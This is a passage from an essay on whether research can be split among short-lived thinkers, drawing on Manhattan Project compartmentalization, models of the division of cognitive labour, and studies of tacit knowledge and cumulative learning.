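| Lewis and Archer | 8 problems in about 9 months | 12 problems in 4 months | About 3.4 times |

Other things changed besides the lecture. Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. The first test of the bomb was also approaching. Faster machines had come into use in November 1944, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the group was still finishing less than one problem a month until the spring.

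According to Archer, much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once. The operators gave each problem its own colour of card, so machines no longer stood idle between packs. Lewis credits the operators with this idea, which required them to know only how work moved around the room, not that the work was for a bomb. But people who know their work matters may try harder to improve it, and Feynman remembered the operators' excitement at learning that they were helping to fight the war.

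A later improvement required more understanding. When the operators found a mistake, they used to go back and repeat the work. They then noticed that a mistake on one card affected only its neighbours at first and spread a little further with each cycle. So they ran a small pack of about ten cards around the mistake and used it to correct the full pack of 50 without stopping. They could do this because the small pack went through the machines faster. When Feynman came back after three days away, the operators were using this method and told him to get out until they had finished. This was a small conceptual insight, because they had stopped treating a mistake as something that spoiled the whole calculation. It depended on knowing how the numbers affected each other, which someone could have explained to them without mentioning a bomb.

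People who had not heard the lecture had useful ideas too. In May 1944 John Johnston, the soldier who maintained the machines, suggested getting a faster kind of multiplier he had seen as a prototype at IBM. His suggestion led to the new machines the group started using in November.

### The boxes on the other side of the wall

Feynman's best example of the harm compartmentalization could do comes from Oak Ridge, where the staff kept getting their uranium measurements wrong despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, but the Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When he finally got there, he saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode.

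The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. It did not know that a far smaller amount, dissolved in water, could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they did not know how the plant stored its uranium.

Oppenheimer's staff calculated safe limits, and Feynman went to inspect the plant. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the next room, just behind the same wall. Like Ought's judges, who saw one step of an argument at a time, a worker in either room could have acted sensibly on everything they could see and still missed the danger. Groves's telephone line would not have helped, because nobody at the plant knew there was anything to report.

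An officer asked Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding how they worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman said that after the explanation, the engineers set up small groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

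When he returned a few months later to look at their plans, he could not read the symbols. He pointed at one that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and saw that he had accidentally found a flaw. They could recognize it because they now knew what they had to prevent.

All of this rests on the memory of a man who enjoyed telling stories in which he got the better of the Army. But the danger doesn't depend on how he told the story, because it came from two facts in combination, which the rule had deliberately kept in different places.

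### The people who never found out

Nobody gave the lecture to the other computing group at Los Alamos, whose members worked with desk calculators. The group started with about a dozen volunteers, many of them wives of scientists, and grew to 25 people. Mary Frankel, its first supervisor, broke each problem into small steps on a form so that several people could work on it at once. Lewis says this was faster than giving the whole problem to one person and led to fewer mistakes. Before the IBM machines arrived, the group tested the implosion calculation. Each woman did a single operation, such as adding or multiplying, and passed the result on a card to the next. In a contest with the machines soon afterwards, the women kept up for two days before they tired.

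One of these workers told the Nuclear Museum that she asked no questions and knew only that her calculations were connected with the war, and that the project might end the war quickly if it succeeded. So even people who hadn't been told about the bomb could have a strong reason to work hard. The Nuclear Museum also describes an assistant named Chew, who plotted von Neumann's equations without understanding their purpose.

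These examples support Groves, and the plants support him on a much larger scale. Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge and Hanford ran complicated equipment without knowing the goal, and they produced the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. So people can carry out a very large plan without knowing its purpose. However, the scientists and engineers who designed the plants and wrote the procedures knew far more than the operators, so the operators were much like the runs in MAKER, which received a strategy and applied it one move at a time.

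### How much time did secrecy cost?

The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on nuclear reactors first with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and later in Chicago, thought that keeping workers in the dark did enormous harm. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, a senior government science administrator, Szilard (1944) complained that scientists could not discuss the work with each other properly. As a result, he wrote, administrators made mistakes that the scientists recognized immediately but that nobody officially admitted until four or eight months later.

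Szilard's strongest example is an insight that he and Fermi missed. From the autumn of 1940, they were barred from freely exchanging views with Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium at the same university. Szilard and Fermi had made the measurements that mattered, but they did not realise that separated uranium could make a bomb small enough to use. The American government learned this from Britain in mid-1941. Szilard's explanation was that a handful of British physicists had been free to discuss both subjects.

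If he was right, compartmentalization prevented a discovery by keeping apart people who each had part of it. But the Americans may have missed the conclusion partly because few of them were looking for it. Lewis writes that until the end of 1941 the American programme concentrated on producing the material, because there was little point in designing a bomb without it. Fermi was interested in whether a reactor would work, not in bombs. The episode also happened before Groves took over, so it is evidence about secrecy in general, not about his management.

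Several of Szilard's other complaints have little to do with workers' ignorance. He said the project lost four months in 1942 because the Army had chosen an engineering firm that could not do the job. By his account, the scientists in Chicago all knew this and said so freely, but nobody with the power to change the decision listened. He also reported that the cooling system for the Hanford reactors existed only because scientists had disobeyed an order to stop working on such designs.

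Szilard admitted that nobody could say which inventions secrecy had prevented. He argued that there is "no way of telling beforehand what man is likely to discover" a better method, so the only safe policy was to give the basic facts to many capable people. This is a good objection to any need-to-know rule, because whoever decides what others need to know has to guess where the next idea will come from. One idea came from Johnston, the soldier who maintained the IBM machines, and few people would have expected it from him.

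Neither Szilard nor Groves, his main opponent, was a neutral witness. Groves had Szilard under surveillance, and in 1943 refused to end it despite what he called "the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from an official history of the project. In a later interview with the Nuclear Museum, Groves blamed Szilard for turning a colleague against DuPont, the company that built Hanford. Before he opposed secrecy, Szilard had wanted more of it, and the historian Spencer Weart notes that the first arguments over nuclear secrecy revolved around him.

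His forecasts were also too pessimistic. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors and one of the main Oak Ridge plants little better than an even chance of working, but they all worked. The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that histories of the project have dwelt on the scientists' brilliance, whereas Groves saw their work as crucial but only one of many critical parts. A delay in the scientists' work would not necessarily have delayed the bomb by the same amount, because the laboratory also had to wait for the plants to produce the material. Szilard's evidence makes it plausible that secrecy slowed the project by some months before 1942, but it isn't good enough to support an estimate of the total delay.

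### Narrow views and long memories

Compartmentalization did little visible damage to work that someone else had already planned in detail, such as running a plant or doing a long calculation. It did much more harm when success depended on connecting two people's jobs, either to reach a new idea or to notice a danger. Checking could fail for the same reason. The Oak Ridge staff could follow their procedures correctly without discovering that the procedures were unsafe.

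The project provides much less evidence about short working lives. Several of the volunteers who joined the hand-computing group in 1943 were still there when the war ended. The IBM machines ran day and night in three shifts, so each crew took over calculations that another had left unfinished, as the players did in Ought's relay. But these crews came back the next day and remembered what had gone wrong the day before, which let them notice, over many cycles, that mistakes spread slowly from card to card.

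## What do models of divided scientific work say?

Los Alamos could switch to implosion in 1944 partly because Seth Neddermeyer had kept a small programme of experiments going while almost everyone else worked on the gun design. If the laboratory had put everybody on the approach that looked best, it would have had less to fall back on. Philosophers of science have used mathematical models and computer simulations to study how a community should divide its members among rival approaches, and how much those members should tell each other. Anyone who designs a tree or a relay of bounded thinkers has to decide both.

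### Ten chemists and two methods

In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move a continent. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that science was better off because they did, even if each of their choices was unreasonable.

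His model concerns chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, which is the more promising method, or guess and build models. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two.

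Suppose that there are ten chemists, that p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and that k is 0.5 for both:

| On X-rays | On model-building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 82.6% |

If all ten chemists use X-rays, the better method, the community has a 60 per cent chance of success. Six chemists using X-rays would already have a 57 per cent chance, so the other four would add less than three percentage points by joining them, but 26 points by building models.

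Kitcher then asks what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. He assumes everyone on the successful method is equally likely to get it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 6 per cent chance of the prize, while someone who switched to building models alone would have nearly 12 per cent. Chemists keep switching until seven are using X-rays and three are building models, when nobody can gain by switching. Selfish chemists therefore come very close to the best split, unlike chemists who each sensibly choose the better method.

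In 2003 Michael Strevens developed this into a defence of the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the prestige and anyone who comes second gets little or none. He argued that the rule encourages scientists to divide themselves efficiently among projects. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that it also discourages them from repeating each other's experiments, so the argument works only if published findings are already reliable.

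Selfishness can also stop a community from taking up a method that achieves little until several people work on it, a case Kitcher considers. If the values of p stay the same but a method needs four people to reach its full potential, then by his formula a lone model-builder would have a chance of under 5 per cent and would do better to stay on X-rays. Two people who moved to model-building together would each have a 7.5 per cent chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

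Whoever is at the top of a tree like HCH has that power, because the workers follow their instructions and have no prize to win. But Kitcher's chemists also know how promising each method is. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealisation of the rough judgments that scientists really make. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, small changes to two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models make them behave quite differently.

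The split hardly matters for a very large group. A tree with a billion workers could staff every method that anyone had listed. With 60 chemists, putting 30 on each method would bring the total chance of success almost to its maximum of 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases neither method works, and more chemists would help only if one of them thought of a third.

### When it helps not to hear the news

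The next model drops the assumption that scientists know how good their options are. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), medical researchers have an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better.
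2. Those who put it above 0.5 test the new treatment. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revises their probability by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
4. They repeat this until everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

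If everyone abandons the new treatment, nobody tests it again, and the community never discovers its mistake.

Zollman shows how this can happen with four researchers who initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test it. The treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that it is better by two-thirds. Seeing both results lowers the most optimistic researcher's odds from about 1.94 to 0.86, and her probability from 0.66 to 0.46, so she gives up like everyone else. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have kept testing. The chance of both results being disappointing is 16 per cent.

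Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each arrangement of researchers. Researchers arranged in a circle, who saw only their own and their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. In the circle, both unlucky results and good ones reached fewer people. Among groups of six with only one person still testing the new treatment, fully connected groups were almost three times as likely as sparse ones to have nobody testing it in the next round.

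Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that Zollman's result holds only when the problem is hard in particular ways, which limits it as an argument for keeping bounded thinkers apart. Zollman had compared treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With Zollman's original rates and 100 researchers, the circle always found the better treatment and the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time. The circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

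Isolation helped more when each researcher collected only a little evidence before reporting it, as a short-lived thinker would have to. But the proposals depend on very large groups, where isolation had almost no benefit and made the work take much longer.

A community can also protect an unpopular idea without hiding results from anyone. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some members keep testing it whatever the others find, or requiring more data before anybody gives it up. A tree could instruct some of its workers to do this. But a community can protect an idea too much. Lecture slides from the University of Washington on Zollman's later work conclude that combining stubbornness with isolation is probably harmful. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on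 a theory that works.

### Followers who chased their own tails

The scientists in Kitcher's and Zollman's models choose between two options, but a research topic can usually be studied with thousands of slightly different approaches. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents these approaches as squares on a 101-by-101 map, with similar approaches next to each other. The height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Most of the map is flat, but it has two hills. The scientists start on the flat part and can see only the squares around them.

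Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls climb towards higher ground and ignore everyone else. Followers prefer squares that others have already visited, while mavericks avoid them. In groups of ten, mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of simulations and followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills explored from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a mixture of the two would often be best because mavericks probably cost more.

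Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, then read the computer code. In the rule for followers, somebody had written "greater than or equal to" where the article said "greater than". A follower alone on flat ground would step to a new square, notice that the old one was visited and equally good, and step back, for ever. Another mistake made the controls stand still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground. With both rules corrected, the results for groups of ten looked very different:

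| Kind of scientist | Found both peaks, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, original | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 6,075 | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | none succeeded | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 80 | 121 |

The controls, who paid no attention to each other, now did best, and mavericks no longer helped followers. Alexander and colleagues counted the two kinds separately and found that 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the hills on their own and 21 per cent when they shared the map with 50 mavericks.

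In a more complicated landscape, a scientist's approach is a list of up to 96 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. Scientists change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help. In some runs, whenever a change helped one scientist, all the others copied it. When similar lists tended to have similar values, copying helped a lot, and in one setting it cut the average time from 995 steps to 253. When the values of similar lists were unrelated, copying made almost no difference, because a change that helped one scientist could easily hurt another who had made different choices elsewhere.

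This is a precise version of a problem John Wentworth raised about splitting up work. A tree relies on improvements from one branch still being improvements when combined with results from the others. Alexander and colleagues doubt that scientists can know in advance which kind of landscape they are on. Pöyhönen (2016) also extended the original model in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* and found that diversity and learning from others helped only on sufficiently difficult problems.

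### How far can a scientist see?

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014), Johanna Thoma agrees that a mixture can be useful but rejects the model. She objects that no real scientist has a reason simply to repeat published work, as the followers did, and that scientists can read about, and move to, approaches that are not next to their own. In her model, explorers go as far as they can from what others have done, and extractors find the best result anyone else has published and take the nearest untried square.

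When the simulated scientists could see and move only one square, mixing explorers and extractors did not help. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 per cent of what there was to find, and an even mixture had found 8 per cent. At ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best. At a range of ten, having some explorers also made progress vary much less between simulations. The extractors in these groups were more than four times as productive as the explorers, but they needed the explorers to show them where to go.

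Thoma suggests that extractors with a short range never learn of the explorers' best work, or can't tell where it leads. That is discouraging for thinkers who have time to read only a little. But a newcomer might be more willing than a specialist to move a long way, having not spent years learning to use one approach. In Thoma's model, a single number sets both how far scientists can see and how far they can move. She notes that the two could differ, but leaves that case for later work. That case matters most here, because a bounded thinker may be both flexible and badly informed.

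Even Thoma's scientists sometimes did worse with more information. They progressed more slowly when they could see and move across the whole map than when their range was ten, apparently because the extractors all went to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

### Ten copies of the best solver

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the most able ones. Their solvers search for the highest value on a ring of numbers, and each solver checks only the numbers at a few fixed distances ahead. When one gets stuck, another continues from there. The best individual solvers tend to use similar distances and so get stuck in similar places, whereas a randomly chosen group is more likely to include someone who can continue.

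The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem accompanying this simulation was trivial. In effect, it compares a large mixed team with many copies of the best solver. The copies all get stuck where the original does, while the assumptions guarantee that someone in the mixed team won't get stuck there. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that diversity is generally worth more than ability.

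It does describe a weakness that HCH might have, though, since HCH's copies could all get stuck in the same place. A tree can partly avoid this by giving the copies different questions and reading material, so that they start from different places. That won't help if they all share a mistaken assumption, as many of the matchstick solvers did.

### Experiments with real groups

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested how connections between people affect a group's problem-solving. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. The best treatments required two intermediate discoveries. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's solutions, and in others each person could see only some members' solutions. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that the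 success rate for the most complex treatments was 58 per cent in partly connected groups and zero in fully connected ones. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the partly connected groups' more varied solutions.

Separation helped only because people could eventually combine their different discoveries. In a later model, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018, *Divide and conquer*) found that a population accumulated the most culture when it was partly connected. HCH meets this condition poorly because its branches can share discoveries only through the workers above them.

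A 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts points the other way. They had groups of 16 people search a map for oil, and varied who could see whose results. Groups in which information could spread quickly did better, even though the problem was designed to favor networks in which it spread slowly. An earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, which Rosenstock and colleagues cite, had suggested that sparse networks do better on harder searches.

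Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. On the oil map, a good location for one person is just as good for everyone, so copying it helps immediately. In the virus game, a group whose members all copied the best early treatment could stop looking for the second discovery they needed. Conceptual work often resembles the virus game more closely, as when Clausius combined the ideas of Carnot and Joule. But Derex and Boyd chose the ingredients for the students, who saw a computer's score for each mixture, while Clausius had to choose which ideas to combine and judge the result without such help.

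### Would it matter if the agents died every round?

Most agents in these simulations live for the whole search, which can last thousands of rounds, but they have almost nothing to remember. A researcher in Zollman's 2007 model carries one number from each round to the next. If every researcher died at the end of the round and left that number on a card for a successor, the results would be the same. The landscape scientists' cards would need slightly more: their position, their direction and the height of the last square they visited.

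The models therefore assume that notes can replace memory, so they can't be evidence that this is true. Critics of bounded thinkers deny it, and it is one of their main objections. To test it, a modeller would have to give the agents a skill that improves with practice and can't be fully recorded in notes, then vary how long the agents live.

The models also leave out the time a scientist needs to catch up on a problem. A scientist who arrives at a square in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape learns everything important about it in one step, with no preparation. Thoma suggests reading a step as about two months of research. On that scale, about 60 one-day workers would have to share the work of a single step, and the models don't describe how.

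The largest gap in these models is that they leave out the invention of new ideas. Each square on the map is an approach the modeller has already described, even if no scientist has visited it yet. When Polymath8 was improving the bound on gaps between primes, its volunteers could have mapped all the ways to adjust the older sieve and spread out over that map more or less efficiently. The map would not have included James Maynard's sieve, because he changed what the weights could depend on. Hong and Page's model comes closest to including such a change, since its solvers can describe the same problem in different ways. But each solver keeps the description it is given at the start, so none has to invent a better one.

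## What is lost when work passes to a newcomer?

In most of these models, a scientist could pass on everything that mattered in a few numbers. Real newcomers need time to read the notes others have left them, and those notes may not contain everything they need.

### How much of a short life is left?

Suppose that someone works on a problem for a time T and spends the first part of it, c, catching up. The share left for new work is

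1 − c/T

Here is that share for someone who has one eight-hour day and for someone who has a 40-hour week:

| Catch-up time | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 90% |
| 7.5 hours | 6% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 80% |

If catching up takes the whole day, a million one-day workers achieve no more than one does. This happened on a small scale in Ought's relay, where some players spent their entire turn reading the notes.

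Better notes help short-lived workers most. If an editor improves the notes enough to cut the catch-up time from 7.5 hours to 3.75, the one-day workers get 8.5 times as much new work done, while the one-week workers get only 12 per cent more done.

The formula treats c as fixed, but in a relay that makes progress, each newcomer has more to learn than the one before.

### Seven hundred years of architecture

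Slate Star Codex's *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by Scott Alexander, follows this problem to its limit. An alchemist asks a soldier to imagine an art that people can learn ten times as fast as they can discover it. Nobody can add to the art without first mastering all of it, and everyone lives for 70 years. (In the story, students start work at birth.)

1. The first architect has no teacher. He does 70 years of research and writes it all down.
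2. The second learns this in seven years and does 63 years of research, which brings the total to 133.
3. The third needs 13.3 years to catch up and has 56.7 left, which brings the total to about 190. (The alchemist says 200, but he has made a mistake in his subtraction.)

The fiftieth architect has about five months left for research, and the hundredth has about a day. The total gets closer and closer to 700 years but never reaches it. In general, if people learn r times as fast as they discover, the total after n lives of length T is

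rT(1 − (1 − 1/r)ⁿ)

and the ceiling is rT. For one-day workers who learn ten times as fast as they discover, the ceiling is ten days' worth of discoveries. The first 22 workers would get nine-tenths of the way there, and a million more could not pass it. To reach the equivalent of Andrew Wiles's seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, the last workers would have to absorb about 2,500 days of discoveries in less than one.

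The soldier objects that architecture doesn't work like this. People who haven't mastered the whole field still make discoveries, and one architect can study walls while another studies windows. The alchemist agrees, and says the ceiling applies only to an art so unified that a seeker must know all of it to learn anything new. Supporters of factored cognition would say that few problems are like that. A volunteer who proves one small statement from a blueprint has to understand that statement, not the whole proof. Critics in effect claim that conceptual insight does require knowing the whole, at least for some problems.

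A reader of the story suggested that fields might keep splitting into smaller branches, as long as some scholars know two branches and can carry ideas between them. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of branches. Ten branches make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950.

### What has happened to inventors

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for signs that inventors have more to learn than they used to. He used 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors from a website of birth dates. He reports these trends:

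- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- Among people who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to change fields between one patent and the next.

Jones argues that a growing burden of knowledge contributed to longer training, because people also specialised more. If training had lengthened only for other reasons, he argues, they should have ended up knowing about more subjects.

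He also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more knowledge behind each patent, teams were larger and lone inventors changed fields less often. The average drug patent had 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for an amusement device. But people got their first patent at about age 29 in nearly every field. Jones's explanation is that people who enter a field with more to learn take on a narrower part of it instead of studying longer.

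This is encouraging for divided work, because people have coped with a growing body of knowledge partly by dividing it up. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could. The story also fits the critics' view, since one person had the idea and needed the team to carry it out.

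Patents are only a rough guide to conceptual work, and the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. The change in age is also small compared with a career, since at that rate the age at first patent would rise by six or seven years in a century. People with long careers have time for the extra study, but a worker who lasts one day does not.

### Can better explanations shorten the climb?

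In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. They think the climb is much harder than it has to be, because researchers publish ideas and move on without working out how to explain them well. They call the result research debt, and the work of reducing it distillation.

Every reader has to work to understand an explanation that only had to be written once. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in total. An editor who saved an hour for each of a million one-day workers would free a million hours, so it would be worth spending many years on a good introduction.

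Someone would have to write the distillation, though, and Olah and Carter argue that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, and that researchers can't leave it to non-experts. The alchemist makes the same point about editors. A textbook that teaches twice as fast would raise the ceiling from 700 years to 1,400, but editors can only rewrite what they have had time to understand, and in a group where everyone has one day, the editors have only one day too. They could still improve short passages, as some of Ought's players did when they tidied a messy document, but reorganising a whole subject is harder to do in pieces.

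Good explanations often change the idea itself, for instance by giving it better notation or a new diagram, and that change can be a conceptual insight. Jones suggests that a scientific revolution could reduce the burden of knowledge by simplifying a field. James Maynard's new sieve did something like this for gaps between primes, since a newcomer could follow his proof without learning the hardest part of Yitang Zhang's. So the group may need conceptual insight to reduce catch-up time, but may be unable to reach that insight until catch-up time is lower.

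### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Even a newcomer with plenty of time can learn only what is in the notes. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the best-known study of what notes leave out. A TEA laser is a powerful gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

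Nobody the sociologist Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there were plenty of articles. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a laser, by visiting them, telephoning them or taking on their staff. Even this often failed at first. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

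Part of the trouble was that the experts did not fully understand their own machines. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group of visitors found this precision impossible to achieve. But a second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

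Competition was also to blame. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles always contained enough to prove the achievement but never enough to let anyone repeat it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Short-lived thinkers with a common goal would have no reason to withhold information, so the study probably makes their task look harder than it would be.

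Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later separated secrecy from other reasons why notes fall short:

| Kind of knowledge | Why a newcomer doesn't get it from the notes |
|---|---|
| Concealed | The writer keeps it secret or has no room for it |
| Mismatched salience | The writer doesn't realise the reader needs it, and the reader doesn't know to ask |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it or demonstrate it |
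| Unrecognised | The writer does it without knowing that it matters |
| Uncognised | The writer does it without knowing how, as people do when they speak their own language |

People could pass on concealed knowledge if they were willing to share it, and longer notes or a video would help with some of the rest. But even willing people can't write down something they don't know they are doing.

Collins's new case was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported extremely long ringing times that nobody in the West could match. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He came back in 1999, and after another week of working together they got a result similar to Moscow's. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian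 present. So the skill could spread, but even experts had to work together for weeks to pass it on.

### How much of this applies to ideas?

Collins's evidence from laser building supports the critics' premise about notes mainly by analogy, because building a laser is not much like thinking of a new concept. He argued that all knowledge is partly tacit, including algebra, where we know without being told that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink. But he studied experimenters because their skills are easier to see, and he admitted that he did not know how to study the growth of theoretical concepts directly.

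The laboratories also had different backgrounds, whereas copies of one person, or runs of one AI model, would start with the same skills, including those that nobody can describe. A new copy or run would lack only what the previous worker had picked up on the job. The loss therefore depends on how much unwritten skill someone develops while working on a single problem, which seems to have been a great deal in the sapphire case.

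A start-up called Transfyr is trying to capture such skills automatically. Its cameras and microphones record biologists at work, and AI models describe every step, according to The New York Times (2026). In one trial, the system detected that a technician known for her good results was letting a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90. She hadn't realised, and the mistake improved the experiment. Collins was optimistic about using the system in molecular biology, where scientists have settled many of the basic questions. He was sceptical about fields where scientists don't yet agree which experiments matter, and those fields need conceptual insight more.

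Scientists can also use tacit knowledge as an excuse when others can't repeat their results. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart briefly improved people's reasoning. When others couldn't repeat the result, Rauscher said they weren't good enough at running the experiment, but later research found little evidence of any effect. A newcomer who can't get a predecessor's idea to work also doesn't know whether the idea is wrong or they lack the skill to make it work, and the predecessor is no longer there to ask.

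### A faster wheel that nobody understood

Newcomers don't always need to understand what they inherit. Maxime Derex, who ran the experiment with the imaginary virus, tested this with a real machine. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the 2019 study.

French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries. Before starting, the next student saw the last two arrangements and how well each had worked. There were 14 chains of five students. Students earned more if their successor did well, so they had a reason to leave useful arrangements.

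The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. To test the students' understanding, the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The fifth generation did no better at this than the first.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. This made almost no difference to the speed of the wheels, and little to how well people understood them. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and how they are balanced around it. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, while 32 got one that covered a single factor and 18 got something irrelevant. Students whose inherited theory covered one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, apparently because they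 tried a narrower range of wheels. Derex said that such people "get stuck with a partially correct solution".

The critics think a successor needs a half-formed theory, but in this experiment such a theory also discouraged people from looking elsewhere. Any relay that tries to develop an idea through notes could have the same problem.

Other researchers dispute how little understanding the students needed. Olivier Morin praised the experiment but pointed out that the students avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel down, rather than trying things at random. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a similar experiment in which people's understanding did increase as the device improved. So improvements can accumulate without understanding, but this may not be typical even for simple machines.

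Homing pigeons can improve a route by passing it to newcomers. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* re-examines a 2017 experiment in which experienced birds flew home with inexperienced ones over several generations, and their routes became more direct. The simplest explanation, that each pair flew roughly the average of the two birds' own routes, fitted best.

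### Choosing whom to copy

Wheels and flight paths improve by small adjustments. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes closer to conceptual work, because participants had to find a method. The experiment involved 3,450 people in 20 populations, each with 12 generations.

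Participants saw six pictures that had a hidden order. They could choose any two to compare, and the pictures swapped places if they were the wrong way round. The aim was to sort all six with as few comparisons as possible. Two methods became much more common than the rest:

- Selection sort compares the first position with each of the others, then the second position with each one after it, and so on. It always works and always takes 15 comparisons.
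- Gnome sort compares neighbours. If two pictures swap, you follow the one that moved back and compare it with its new neighbour, until it stops moving. Then you return to where you were. If the pictures happen to be in order already, this takes only five comparisons.

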